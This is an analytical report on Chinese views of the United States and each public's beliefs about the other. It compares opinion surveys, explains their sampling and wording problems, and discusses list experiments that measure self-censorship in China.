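|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia Group Foundation | Online, about 730 in 2020 | Opinion of the US, five answers with a neutral one | Favourable: 58% (2019), 39% (2020), 35% (2021). Unfavourable: 17% (2019), 28% (2020), 45% (2021), 45% (2022) |
| UC San Diego | Online, urban, about 1,000 a wave | Feeling towards the US, 1 to 10 | 5.77 (June 2019), 4.77 (May 2020) |
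| Liu, Li and Fang | Online, 2,083 over two surveys | Very favourable to very unfavourable | 77% unfavourable (Nov 2020) |
| CISS | Online, 2,662 in 2024 and 2,000 in 2025 | Impression of the US, 1 to 5 | 2.19 (2023), 1.85 (Apr 2024), 2.38 (Jul and Sep 2025) |
| Carter Center and Emory | Online, 2,211 complete responses, ages 18–54 | Attitude to "the United States and its people", five answers with a neutral one | 24% favourable, 33% unfavourable (Sep 2024) |
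| Chicago Council and Carter Center | Telephone, 1,002 | Friend to China or not | 17% friend, 83% not (Apr–Jun 2025) |
| China Pulse | Online, 1,428 and then 2,506 | Feeling thermometer, 0 to 100 | 37 (Jul–Aug 2025), 34 (Oct 2025–Jan 2026) |

Several of these samples are far better educated than the Chinese population. In the 2024 CISS survey, 85% of respondents had a college, vocational college or higher degree, and in the telephone poll 68% were college graduates or had studied further. In China's 2020 census, about 15% of the whole population had any college education. Only 7% of the CISS respondents were over 60, compared with nearly a quarter of Chinese adults. 21% belonged to the Communist Party, more than twice the national share.

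### Why the results do not form one line

Two surveys from 2024 show how much results can vary between pollsters. CISS found in April that 76% of respondents had an unfavourable impression of the United States, while Zeller and colleagues found 33% in September. Both surveys were online and offered a neutral answer. Scoring the September answers from 1 to 5, as CISS does, gives an average of about 2.80, compared with 1.85 in April. That gap of 0.95 is nearly twice the largest year-to-year change CISS has recorded.

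Chinese opinion is unlikely to have improved that much in five months, and nothing that happened between the two governments that summer would explain it. The wording is a more likely cause, since the September question covered the United States "and its people", and Chinese respondents think much better of Americans than of the US government. The September sample also left out everyone over 54, and the two surveys may have used very different panels. Nobody has tested how much each factor contributed.

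A similar gap appeared in 2020 and 2021. *What Do Chinese People Think of Developed Countries?* (Liu, Li and Fang, 2021), published in The Diplomat, gives an unfavourable share of 77% for November 2020. Four months later, *Democracy in Disarray* (Hannah and Gray, 2021) found 45% unfavourable and 20% neutral. The neutral option could explain only part of the gap, because counting every neutral respondent as unfavourable would raise the total to just 65%. Some people may also have warmed to the United States after Biden took office in January.

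The scales cause trouble too. An average of 2.38 on the CISS scale looks like nearly half of 5, and Zeller and colleagues describe it in their 2026 report as "still less than 50 percent". But the scale starts at 1, so dividing by 5 would turn even the worst possible score into 20%. The position on the scale is

(2.38 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.345

or about 35% of the way from the most negative answer to the most positive. This is not a share of people and, like a thermometer average, it does not show how widely the answers vary.

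The converted figure is close to the China Pulse thermometer readings of 37 and 34, but the similarity proves little because the result depends on the scale. In its 2025 survey, CISS also asked for a rating from 0 to 100, as part of an experiment in which some respondents first read a news report. Those who read nothing gave the United States an average of 40.67, or 41% of the way up the scale, compared with 35% for the converted figure.

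In the 2026 report, Zeller and colleagues set their thermometer beside the 83% who said "not a friend", the CISS score of 2.38, the 23.5% favourable share from 2024 and the 39% from 2020, and correctly note that all of these are unfavourable on balance. The figures do not form a trend, because the question changes each time. In date order, they would look like a steady decline from 39% to 23.5% to 17%, followed by a recovery to 35%. The 17% is also an average over interviews before and after the tariff truce of May 2025, which raised the share calling the United States a friend.

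### Changes within a single series

Comparing a survey with its own earlier rounds avoids most of these problems. Guang, Roberts and colleagues accept that respondents to their San Diego surveys may lean towards answers the government approves of, but argue that a trend is still meaningful when the samples are comparable and the questions identical. If the bias is the same size in each round, it cancels out when the rounds are compared. The argument fails if the pressure to give a safe answer changes as relations worsen.

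The San Diego surveys provide good evidence that Chinese feelings towards the United States cooled between June 2019 and May 2020. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average fell from 5.77 to 4.77, or from slightly warm to slightly cool, since the midpoint is 5.5. With two samples of 1,000, chance could produce a difference of at most about 0.4 points, even if respondents were as divided as the scale allows. Feelings towards South Korea barely changed, from 5.88 to 5.89, so the second sample is unlikely to have been simply harsher about foreign countries.

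The Eurasia Group Foundation's surveys also found a decline. Axios' *Admiration in China for American democracy* (2019) reports that 58% of Chinese respondents had a positive view of the United States in the first survey. In the second, 39% did. Interviews for the second survey ended on 3 March 2020, when Covid-19 had hit China but had hardly begun to spread in the United States. Much of the decline therefore came before the two governments started blaming each other for the pandemic, as did much of the decline in American views of China.

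By March 2021 the favourable share had slipped slightly further, to 35%. The neutral share fell more, from 33% to 20%, while the unfavourable share rose from 28% to 45%. In *Democracy’s Promise*, Hannah, Linetsky and colleagues (2022) found that the unfavourable share was again 45% a year later, with slightly more of it "very" unfavourable.

The San Diego record is harder to interpret after 2020. *China from the Ground Up*, by Liu, Guang and colleagues, reviews the first 16 waves, which ended in January 2024, and describes a low in 2020 followed by a partial recovery. It dates the recovery to Biden's first year in office in one place and to late 2022 in another. The scale also ran from 0 to 10 in some waves and from 1 to 10 in others, so a change of scale could look like a drop in opinion in the raw scores. A group that averages 4.77 on the longer-established 1-to-10 scale would average about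 4.2 if it placed itself at the same relative point between 0 and 10.

The CISS score for the United States fell from 2.19 in 2023 to 1.85 in April 2024, then rose to 2.38 in 2025. Japan's score fell even more in 2024, by 0.51, and nearly every other score fell by between 0.2 and 0.5, with Russia the exception. Either Chinese respondents had come to view most of the world less favorably, or that year's sample rated countries more harshly.

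The rise of 0.53 in 2025 is stronger evidence of a change in views of the United States specifically, because Russia's score fell over the same period, from 3.66 to 3.49. The rise is also far larger than the difference of about 0.12 that chance would produce in samples of this size, even if opinion were as polarised as possible. Other answers moved in the same direction. The share who thought relations had improved over the past year rose from 8% to 28%, and the share who were pessimistic about the next five years fell from 36% to 23%.

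The CISS results may not be comparable across years. For 2025 the institute added neutral and "don't know" answers to some questions and recalculated the older results to match, but it didn't list the questions it had changed. The favourability question already had a neutral answer in 2024, so it may not have been among them. If the figures are comparable, Chinese and American opinion both reached a low around 2024 and then improved, though three readings are limited evidence of a trend.

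China Pulse's thermometer reading fell in 2025, from 37 in the summer to 34 in the autumn and winter. This and the CISS result can both be right, because CISS compared the summer of 2025 with the spring of 2024, while China Pulse compared it with the months that followed. The drop is also small, and the summer wave was a pilot. The share who agreed that the United States threatens China's national security changed more, rising from 61% to 73%, with only trivial differences in question wording.

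The Carter Center and Emory have since collected newer data. *Wary but Willing* (2026), from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, announces an event on China Pulse findings from before and after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, but gives no figures. The newest published numbers therefore come from interviews that ended on 1 January 2026, before any of the four leaders' meetings that year.

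Older surveys suggest how far opinion has fallen over the long run. Liu and colleagues cite Pew polls in which the favourable share in China reached 58% in 2010 and stayed at or above 40% through 2016. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that in a 2016 survey, Chinese respondents rated the United States 67 out of 100 on average, while Americans rated China 44. The China Pulse reading of 34 is about half the 2016 Chinese average. The samples differ, so the exact drop of 33 points is unreliable. But method alone probably cannot explain the drop, because it is larger than the gap between the two 2024 surveys, which was about 24% of the scale.

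### Age, education and income

Younger Chinese now seem to view the United States more favourably than older Chinese do, and American views of China show the same age pattern. Kafura and colleagues found that younger Chinese were somewhat more likely to call the United States a friend, and in China Pulse the country's thermometer rating falls with respondents' age. CISS found a similar pattern for foreign countries in general, with an average score of 2.68 among people aged 18 to 44 and 2.28 among those aged 60 and over. It has not published scores for the United States by age.

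In 2022, however, Hannah and colleagues found that people over 61 were the Chinese age group most favourable to the United States, far more so than those under 36. Attitudes could have changed between the two polls, but the sample is a simpler explanation. The few older people who answer online surveys in China are likely to be richer and better connected than others their age. The telephone poll, in which 18% of respondents were 60 or older, is a better measure of that generation's views.

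Chinese people with more education and higher incomes also tend to feel warmer toward the United States. In the later China Pulse wave, people earning at least 200,000 yuan a year (about $28,000) gave the United States an average rating of 40, compared with 34 among those earning less. Contact with the country may be part of the reason. Hannah and colleagues report that 53% of Chinese respondents who had visited the United States liked American democracy, compared with 19% of those who had not. But people who choose to visit and can afford the trip may already have liked the country.

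People who feel warmer toward the United States do not always fear it less. The best-educated respondents in China Pulse were slightly more likely than average to call the United States a security threat, at 75%. In the telephone poll, too, people with college degrees were more likely to consider economic competition and a conflict over Taiwan major threats. By contrast, only 42% of the richest group saw a threat, but that group is small.

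The samples contain too many graduates and often too few old people, so they probably make Chinese opinion of the United States look more favorable than it is, though it is hard to say by how much. The 2024 CISS survey had one of the most educated samples and one of the most negative results, so education cannot be the main reason the polls disagree.

### The American government and the American people

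Chinese respondents view the American government and people differently, much as Americans do with China. In the 2024 CISS survey, 81% had an unfavourable view of the US government and its policies, while 82% had a neutral or favourable view of ordinary Americans. Most of the latter were neutral, with about 70% of all respondents choosing the middle answer and only about one in nine a favourable one. Fewer than 2% had a very unfavourable view of both.

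In the same survey, 76% of respondents viewed "the United States" unfavourably, much closer to the figure for the US government than to the figure for the American people. Respondents who hear only the country's name seem to think mainly of its government. The CISS favourability series is therefore a fair guide to views of the government that would sign an AI agreement, while the friendlier result from September 2024 is a poor one. In the 2025 CISS survey, respondents gave the US government an average score of 2.07, about 27% of the way up the scale and lower than their score for the country as a whole.

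Chinese respondents view American culture more favorably than American policy. In the Eurasia Group Foundation's 2022 survey, 59% of Chinese respondents said American films, music and television had a positive influence on China. In the 2024 Global Times survey, 60% said they loved American films and television, and 56% said they loved American sports leagues such as the NBA.

This goodwill does not fully extend to contact between the two peoples. Only 29% of China Pulse respondents saw education as a common interest of the two countries. Asked how Beijing should respond to American visa restrictions on Chinese students and workers, 40% wanted matching restrictions on Americans in China, 32% wanted to keep the current rules and 28% wanted to encourage more Americans to come.

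### Support for trade despite dislike

Most Chinese respondents want economic ties with the United States, although most do not view the country favourably. In September 2024, 70% agreed that friendly and peaceful relations with the United States were necessary for China's prosperity, and only 6% disagreed. In the same sample, 23.5% had a favourable attitude to the United States, so at least 46% thought good relations necessary without having a favourable view. The statement mentioned peace, friendship and prosperity together, which probably encouraged agreement, but other questions give similar results.

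In the telephone poll, 71% said that trade with the United States strengthened China's security, and 56% named trade and economic ties as the most important basis of the relationship. Common security interests came second, at 27%, and shared values last, at 15%. Asked about international trade in general, 73% said it was good for their own standard of living and 76% said it was good for creating jobs in China.

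Few people in China seem to believe that America has cheated them on trade, though the same complaint about China has been central to American politics. When CISS asked in 2025 who had gained more from trade between the two countries since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, nearly half of respondents said both had gained equally. Another 32% said China had gained more, and only 9% said the United States had. About half thought both sides were losing from the trade war.

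In China Pulse, 75% of respondents named trade and the economy as a common interest, more than named any other subject. But among those who considered the United States a security threat, 80% named its international economic influence as part of the threat, almost as many as named Taiwan.

Although respondents support trade, most also favor retaliation. In the Global Times survey, 58% wanted China to retaliate against American restrictions, although most of them preferred a moderate response to a full-scale one. CISS found that 85% supported countermeasures when the United States raised tariffs. About four in five respondents cited safeguarding national dignity as a reason, more than cited protecting industries or gaining leverage in negotiations.

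## Whether people in China tell pollsters what they think

People in China probably hide some of their political opinions from pollsters, but nobody knows how much this affects their answers about the United States. The best evidence comes from experiments on support for China's own leaders, in which direct questions seem to overstate support by 4 to nearly 30 percentage points. Fear is only one source of error. Pollsters also miss some groups, the law restricts what they can ask, and people may sincerely believe what state media have told them.

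### Who takes part

In the best surveys of China, interviewers visit the homes of a random national sample. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex 2025) reports that such surveys have become harder for foreign and Chinese researchers to run together over the past ten years. Many researchers now pay people who volunteer for online panels instead. These volunteers tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population, and some answer surveys almost for a living and rush through them. Bots posing as respondents are also a growing problem.

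Telephone polls reach people who would never join an online panel, but they have sampling problems too. The 2025 poll of China used only mobile numbers. China's four mobile networks had over 1.75 billion subscriptions, more than one per person, so people with two phones had two chances of a call. Kafura and colleagues report that interviewers worked in Mandarin, although some could switch to a major dialect such as Cantonese. Without them, the poll would have missed people who speak little Mandarin, many of them old and rural.

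Weighting can make up for having too few older villagers in a survey only if those who answer think much like those who don't, and it can't help when a group is missing entirely. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

As a rough illustration of how much coverage could matter, suppose that a fifth of adults never appear in online panels and that 24% of everyone else has a favourable view of the United States. The national figure would be 21% if only 10% of the missing fifth shared that view, and 27% if 40% did. Errors of about three percentage points matter when comparing polls, but they would not turn a large majority into a minority.

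### What pollsters may ask

China bars foreign organisations from conducting their own polls there. Under the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004), they have to work through a specially licensed firm, and anything beyond market research also needs government approval. The same rules apply to Chinese organisations that plan to give their results to foreigners. Chongqing's statistics bureau still cited the 2004 measures as a basis for its own licensing rules in June 2025. Foreign investors cannot avoid the rules by buying a Chinese polling firm, because China's *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition)* bars them from investing in social surveys.

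To get approval, the firm submits the full questionnaire, the survey plan and its contract with the foreign client. Officials have 20 working days to decide and can take ten more. If the firm wants to change the project afterwards, it must apply again. The Measures forbid any survey that might endanger national unity, harm the national interest or undermine social stability. These grounds are so broad that pollsters have good reason to drop a risky question before an official sees it.

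The front page of an approved questionnaire has to show the approval number and the name of the office that granted it. This may reassure some respondents that the survey is legal and remind others that the government is involved.

### What respondents dare to say

Self-censorship means giving a pollster a safe answer instead of one's real opinion. People do this partly out of fear, because they can't know who will see their answers, although Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer. Chinese students take exams on Communist Party ideology, and some people also treat a survey as an exam and look for the correct answer.

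People who do not want to reveal an opinion can also refuse to answer. Truex and a colleague estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in surveys, based on how often people skip such questions. But in the 2025 telephone poll, hardly anyone skipped the question of whether the United States is a friend. This could mean that people felt free to answer, or that those who were nervous had already ended the call.

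*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier studies and finds that richer, better-educated and urban respondents are less likely to refuse to answer a question but more likely to answer it falsely. Some of the poorer and less educated people who refuse may simply not understand the question. Polls about the United States include far too many graduates, so they may also include too many of the people most likely to give a safe answer instead of their real opinion.

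### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them having to state it. To estimate how many people trust the central government, for example, a pollster divides respondents into two groups at random. Each person in the first group sees a list of harmless items and reports how many they trust, but not which ones. The four items in *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) were neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. The second group sees the same four items plus the central government.

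Nobody can tell whether someone in the second group who answers "three" trusts the government. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should trust the same number of the four original items on average. Any difference between the two groups' average answers must come from the fifth item.

If the first group trusts 2.10 items on average and the second trusts 2.75, the difference of 0.65 gives an estimate that 65% of people trust the central government. If 90% say they trust it when asked directly, the 25-point gap is the estimate of self-censorship.

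The standard error depends on how much the counts vary within each group. If the standard deviation is 1 in both, which is typical for a list of this length, then

standard error = √(1² / 1,000 + 1² / 1,000) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% range runs from about 56% to 74%. Had the pollster put a direct question to all 2,000 people, the standard error would have been only 1.1 points. The list is less precise because people differ in how many of the harmless items they trust, and this variation obscures the effect of the fifth item. To match the precision of the direct question, the list experiment would need about 35,000 people. Results for a subgroup of 500 would have a margin of more than 17 points either way.

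The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth item does not change how they count the others. It does not protect someone who trusts none or all of the items, because a count of zero or five reveals their answer. Including an item that few people trust, such as drug users, makes a count of five rare. In Nicholson and Huang's lists of four, at most 5.5% of respondents chose zero or four.

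### Experiments on support for China's leaders

One of the largest gaps between answers to direct and indirect questions is in support for Xi Jinping. Truex describes a study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick in which about 95% of respondents supported Xi when asked directly, but only 65–70% did in a list experiment. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November.

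Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used online list experiments to test four common measures of regime support and found gaps of 16 to 22 points between direct and indirect answers. Truex reports that the range was 24.5 to 26.5 points in the version published in 2019. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, gives Robinson and Tannenberg's estimate of confidence in the national government as 66%, and cites an earlier online experiment by Li, Shi and Zhu that put trust in national leaders at 62%.

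Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China abolished its presidential term limit. They found a smaller gap for trust in the central government and a large one for the abolition. The political scientist Wenfang Tang found the smallest gap, using a list experiment in a national face-to-face survey in 2012–13.

| Experiment | Question | Direct | List | Gap |
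|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, face to face | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu, online | Trust in national leaders | about 90% | 62% | 28 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg, online | Confidence in national government | about 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang, online | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, online | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
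| Nicholson and Huang, online | Support for abolishing the term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, online | Support for Xi | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |

The direct figures in the second and third rows are each the sum of the list estimate and the gap. The term-limit row excludes people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question.

List experiments could underestimate self-censorship. Respondents who think the government can see their screen may not trust the list, and would count the pro-government statement to be safe. Tang's small gap has a similar weakness. His respondents faced an interviewer, and people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count list items on their fingers, which makes their answers less anonymous. Others could also check some of his harmless statements, such as whether a respondent went to a sports match every week.

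Carelessness could have the opposite effect, making self-censorship look more common than it is. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, and that difference of 0.5 pulls every estimate towards 50%. Suppose a third of Nicholson and Huang's respondents answered at random and the rest were as trusting as the direct answers suggest. Estimated trust would then be 77% for the central government and 65% for local government, close to the actual results, without anyone having lied out of fear. A third would be a high share of careless respondents, even for a paid panel. The same assumption would give 56% support for abolishing the term limit, far above the 37% in the experiment, so this kind of carelessness cannot explain everything.

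A gap of 5.3 points could also easily be due to chance. The 95% range for trust in local government extends below 50%, which means the margin of error is more than 17 points.

Most of these experiments still suggest that surveys overstate support, probably by somewhere between Tang's 4 points and the largest gaps found online. Truex concludes that surveys exaggerate support for the Communist Party but that the support is broad. Some of the exaggeration may come from politeness rather than fear, since Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adjust their behaviour to make a good impression were more likely to overstate their trust in the central government.

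Self-censorship can also distort comparisons between groups. Li and colleagues used two national face-to-face surveys to test the common finding that people who benefit from welfare programmes trust local officials more. The finding held in a 2014 survey that asked about trust directly, but disappeared or even reversed in a 2015 survey that used a list experiment. The finding that richer and better-educated Chinese people feel warmer towards the United States comes entirely from direct questions, and nobody has checked it with a list experiment.

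### What people believe

People who repeat propaganda to a pollster are answering honestly if they believe it. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports that in a 2024 Tsinghua University survey, only 6% of respondents mainly blamed Russia for the war in Ukraine, while 42% blamed third parties, meaning neither Russia nor Ukraine. Chinese state media have long blamed the United States and NATO for the war. Many of the 42% probably believe this and would say the same to a friend. A list experiment would not change sincere answers like these, because it removes only the reason to lie.

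Chinese people's distrust of the United States would not get in the way of an AI agreement if they are only pretending to feel it. If the distrust is sincere, they would react the same way wherever their opinion came from, at least until state media begin to tell them something else.

The media can affect both what people believe and what they dare to say. In an experiment in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, participants watched a video about a law and could then give feedback on it. The videos changed their willingness to give feedback, perhaps largely by changing their beliefs about what other people thought. Before watching, participants had rated themselves as more tolerant of opposition to the law than they expected others to be.

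### What this means for questions about the United States

No list experiment on Chinese views of the United States appears to have been published. The results on Chinese leaders are a poor substitute, because the safe answer about Xi is always to support him, while the safe answer about the United States depends on the official line. That answer was hostile in 2020, during the dispute over the origins of Covid-19, but may have been friendlier in September 2026, when Xi was a guest at the White House. When the official line is unclear, a neutral answer may be safest. Among people who gave a neutral answer about the term limit, only 44% supported its abolition in the list experiment, so most of them seem to have been hiding their opposition.

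Self-censorship may also be weaker on this subject, since praising America is not the same as criticising the Party. Truex describes a survey by Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li on the more dangerous topic of Taiwan, in which about 55% of respondents considered unification by force acceptable. Liu and Li suspected that social pressure had inflated that figure. Yet 22% accepted Taiwan's de facto separation, which Beijing rejects, so many respondents were evidently willing to depart from the official line.

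Even a large amount of self-censorship would not overturn the most lopsided results. In the 2025 telephone poll, 83% said the United States was not a friend. If 28% of all respondents gave that answer while secretly considering it a friend, 55% would still have answered "not a friend" sincerely. The same amount of self-censorship would reduce the 76% who reported an unfavourable impression of the United States in Tsinghua's 2024 survey to 48%, so that majority is less secure.

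Researchers could test this directly by adding "the American government" to a list like Nicholson and Huang's. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes another option, the endorsement experiment, in which researchers ask everyone about the same policy but tell only a random half who supports it. If support for a proposal were lower among people told that Washington backed it, researchers would learn something about respondents' views of Washington without asking about it.

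### Which results to rely on

Large gaps between countries in the same poll are more reliable than any one country's score, because the same people answered the same question in the same way. In the 2025 telephone poll, respondents rated Russia and North Korea the friendliest of ten countries and the United States the least friendly. These ratings match Beijing's own alignments, so self-censorship could have widened the gap. *Chinese are much more negative about US than Europe, survey finds*, by Lo in the South China Morning Post, describes an online survey of mostly urban, educated people. They viewed European countries, especially Germany, much more warmly than the United States, so they did not view all Western countries alike. Small gaps mean little. In the telephone poll, 18% called Japan a friend and 17% called the United States one, which is a tie.

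Changes within one series are also fairly reliable if the sample, the question and the pressure on respondents stay much the same. A change is more credible when different methods show it. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Declining Chinese attitudes toward the United States amid COVID-19*, found a marked decline after late 2019 in all four of their studies, which used different data and methods. Changes that coincide with a change in the official line are the hardest to interpret. After the tariff truce of May 2025, more respondents in the telephone poll called the United States a friend. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may only have felt freer to say what they already thought.

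## What each public thinks the other country wants

Most Americans believe that China wants to dominate the world, and most survey respondents in China believe that the United States is trying to hold their country back. Each belief matches only part of what the other public says it wants. When pollsters asked in 2025 how each government should treat the other, Americans and Chinese gave almost identical answers.

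### What Americans think China wants

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that 78% of Americans said China wants to play a dominant role in the world, 11% said a shared leadership role and 8% said no leadership role. The question was in one of two online surveys, each of just over 1,000 people, that the Council ran with the broadcaster NPR and the polling company Ipsos on 13–15 March and 1–3 May 2026.

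Americans agree much more about China's ambitions than about whether they like the country. Some 89% of Republicans, 76% of Democrats and 75% of independents thought China wanted a dominant role. Democrats have warmed to China and mostly want to cooperate with it, so their friendlier feelings evidently do not depend on thinking its aims are modest. The results of the Council's autumn survey with Brookings were consistent with this.

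Many Americans may think China wants economic dominance. In the spring surveys, 56% said China's growing economic power was a greater threat to the United States than its growing military power, 29% said the reverse, and 13% saw no threat.

People can think a country is seeking dominance and still want to cooperate with it. In July 2026, 57% of Americans favoured cooperation with China. If 78% still thought, as in the spring, that China was seeking dominance, at least 35% (78 + 57 − 100) held both views.

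### What people in China want for China

The Chicago Council contrasts the 78% of Americans who say China wants a dominant role with its 2025 telephone poll of China, saying that "only 41 percent of Chinese agree". But interviewers asked the Chinese respondents what role China *should* play, and 48% said a shared leadership role, 41% a dominant one and 11% no leadership role. Someone who prefers shared leadership may still think the government in Beijing wants more. Interviewers did not ask what respondents thought the government wants, so the 41% neither confirms nor contradicts the American belief.

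What a public wants is a poor guide to what its government intends, especially where voters cannot remove their leaders. The two differ in democracies too. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* (Smeltz and Dong, 2025) reports that in 2023, 66% of Americans wanted their country to share world leadership and only 22% wanted it to be the dominant leader. A Chinese official would be unwise to conclude from this that Washington does not want to stay ahead. Scholars also disagree about Beijing's aims, and some dispute that it seeks global dominance.

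Chinese public opinion can still make it easier or harder for leaders to act, and leaders also influence public opinion. Smeltz and Dong suggest that Chinese opinion may be split because official language has shifted from the combative "Wolf Warrior" diplomacy of Xi's first decade to talk of a shared future for mankind. Beijing has also said for decades that it will never seek hegemony, so "shared leadership" was probably the safer answer to give an interviewer, and the true share who want China to dominate could be higher than 41%.

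The fairest comparison is between the two publics' answers about their own countries. In China, 41% of respondents wanted their country to dominate, compared with 22% in the United States. Among Republicans the figure was 36%, not far below China's, while among Democrats it was 16%.

Americans have also tended to assume that ordinary Chinese people are more aggressive than Americans are. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes an experiment that Daniel Ames and colleagues published in 2012. The American participants said they would prefer to reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate. Participants who felt they had much in common with Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who felt they had little in common were more likely to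 imagine the Chinese as competitive and keen to dominate. The experiment had no Chinese participants, so it could not show whose guesses were right.

### What people in China think the United States wants

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) ran an online survey on 1–11 July and 5–11 September 2025 that asked, "Which statements about the US strategy toward China do you agree with?" About 79% agreed that the United States was "attempting to contain China's development and rise". About 15% agreed that it hoped to cooperate with China for common prosperity, and 13% that it hoped for healthy competition. Respondents could evidently choose more than one statement, since the shares add up to about 107%.

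The 79% figure is approximate. CISS had 2,000 valid responses, and no whole number of people out of 2,000 gives the published 78.84%, so the figure must come from a smaller group or from some adjustment. Three-quarters of the sample also read a news report about trade before answering questions about the United States. These reports changed how warmly people rated the country, so they may also have affected views of its strategy.

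Self-censorship could also have raised the figure, since in March 2023 Xi publicly accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing China.

American opinion gives some support to the Chinese belief. In July 2025, 78% of Americans wanted their government to limit China's power, either as its main policy or when appropriate. In the spring of 2026, 69% supported banning American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 61% of Democrats. Someone in China might reasonably see such a ban as containment, even though many Americans would call it a security precaution.

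Among Americans, 78% wanted to cooperate with China, either as the main policy or when appropriate, yet only about 15% of CISS respondents in China thought the United States hoped to cooperate. In the spring of 2026, 37% of Americans described China as a rival to compete with and 21% as an adversary in conflict with the United States, down from 29% in 2021. CISS asked about US strategy, however, so a respondent could be right about the government's aims while knowing little about what American voters want.

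### The same questions in both countries

The best evidence of common ground comes from two surveys that the Chicago Council designed to be compared: the telephone poll of China from April to June 2025 and an online survey of 2,148 Americans from 18 to 30 July 2025. Smeltz and Dong report the results of both.

| Question | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Own country should take an active part in world affairs | 60% | 90% |
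| Own country is the greatest in the world | 53% | 69% |
| Own country should share leadership / dominate / not lead | 66% / 22% / 12% (2023) | 48% / 41% / 11% |
| Own military is stronger / equal / weaker | 53% / 34% / 11% | 31% / 39% / 29% |
| Own economy is stronger / equal / weaker | 34% / 31% / 33% | 32% / 31% / 37% |
| Own country should pursue global free trade | 55% | 60% |
| Policy towards the other: cooperate / do both / limit its power | 18% / 60% / 18% | 23% / 61% / 15% |

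The two publics are closest on policy towards each other. In both countries, about six in ten said their government should cooperate with the other country when appropriate and limit that country's power when appropriate. Smeltz and Dong's summary words this as cooperating "when possible" and limiting "when necessary", which makes cooperation sound like the normal policy and limits the exception, but their fuller description uses "when appropriate" for both.

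When the Council offered only two choices in July 2025, 53% of Americans preferred cooperation, compared with 18% when the mixed answer was also available. If similar people answered both versions, then of the 60% who gave the mixed answer, about 35 points go to cooperation when people have to choose, and about 25 go to limiting China's power.

The two-way question therefore mostly records which way people with mixed views lean. It can exaggerate changes in opinion, because someone who moves from slightly favouring limits to slightly favouring cooperation counts as much as someone who gives up firm hostility. Some of the 13-point rise in support for cooperation between 2024 and 2025 probably came from such small shifts.

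A two-way choice can also make the public look more divided than it is. In July 2025 it produced a split of 53% to at most 47%, which suggested that about half the country wanted engagement and the other half confrontation. In the three-way version, only 18% wanted to limit China's power without also cooperating. A policy that combined an AI agreement with continued limits on chip exports would be closer to what most Americans said they wanted than either two-way answer suggests.

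Respondents who choose the mixed answer decide for themselves what is appropriate, so two of them could disagree about every actual decision, including whether to sign an AI agreement. The similar shares, 60% and 61%, show that few people in either country want pure confrontation, but they don't show that the two publics would accept the same terms.

The telephone poll of China did not include a version of the question with only two options. Such a version could have put support for cooperation anywhere from 23%, if everyone in the middle had chosen limiting American power, to 84%, if they had all chosen cooperation.

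The two publics agree less about which country has the stronger military. Just over half of Americans thought that the United States did, while 70% of Chinese thought that China's military was at least as strong. In a negotiation over equal limits, people who think the two sides are already equal may consider the limits fair, while those who think their own side is ahead may see them as giving up a lead. The publics hardly differed on the economy, with about a third in each country thinking their own was stronger.

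### Whether people see how their own side looks

Each public may be suspicious of the other partly because people know their own side's motives but have to guess the other's. This can create a security dilemma even if neither country wants conflict. One country arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms in response, and the first country takes the response as proof that the rival was hostile all along. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described something similar in 1961, after visiting the Soviet Union. He wrote that the distorted Soviet picture of the United States was curiously like the American picture of the Soviet Union, and called this a mirror image.

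In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek looked for security dilemma thinking in the American and Chinese publics, using parallel survey experiments they ran in both countries in 2016. According to Abbe, respondents judged each side's motives in two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii.

Respondents in both countries tended to say their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more negatively than Americans judged Chinese ones. Self-censorship could explain some of that difference, which may have narrowed since 2016.

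The researchers also tested a common remedy by asking some respondents to consider the other country's perspective before choosing a policy. This increased Americans' support for answering a conciliatory move with another one, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after the other side had eased off. Abbe's explanation is that the Chinese respondents saw de-escalation as a sign of weakness.

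The opposite effects make sense if people bring their existing beliefs to the exercise. Someone who thinks the other government is frightened may conclude that a friendly gesture would calm it, while someone who thinks it is aggressive will imagine it looking for weakness and may conclude that the same gesture would encourage it. According to a summary of the paper on Quek's University of Hong Kong page, taking the other's perspective can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

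Self-censorship is less of a problem for this part of the experiment than for the comparison between countries, because it should affect Chinese respondents about equally whether or not they first considered the American view. It could still distort the result if thinking about the United States made people more eager to give a patriotic answer.

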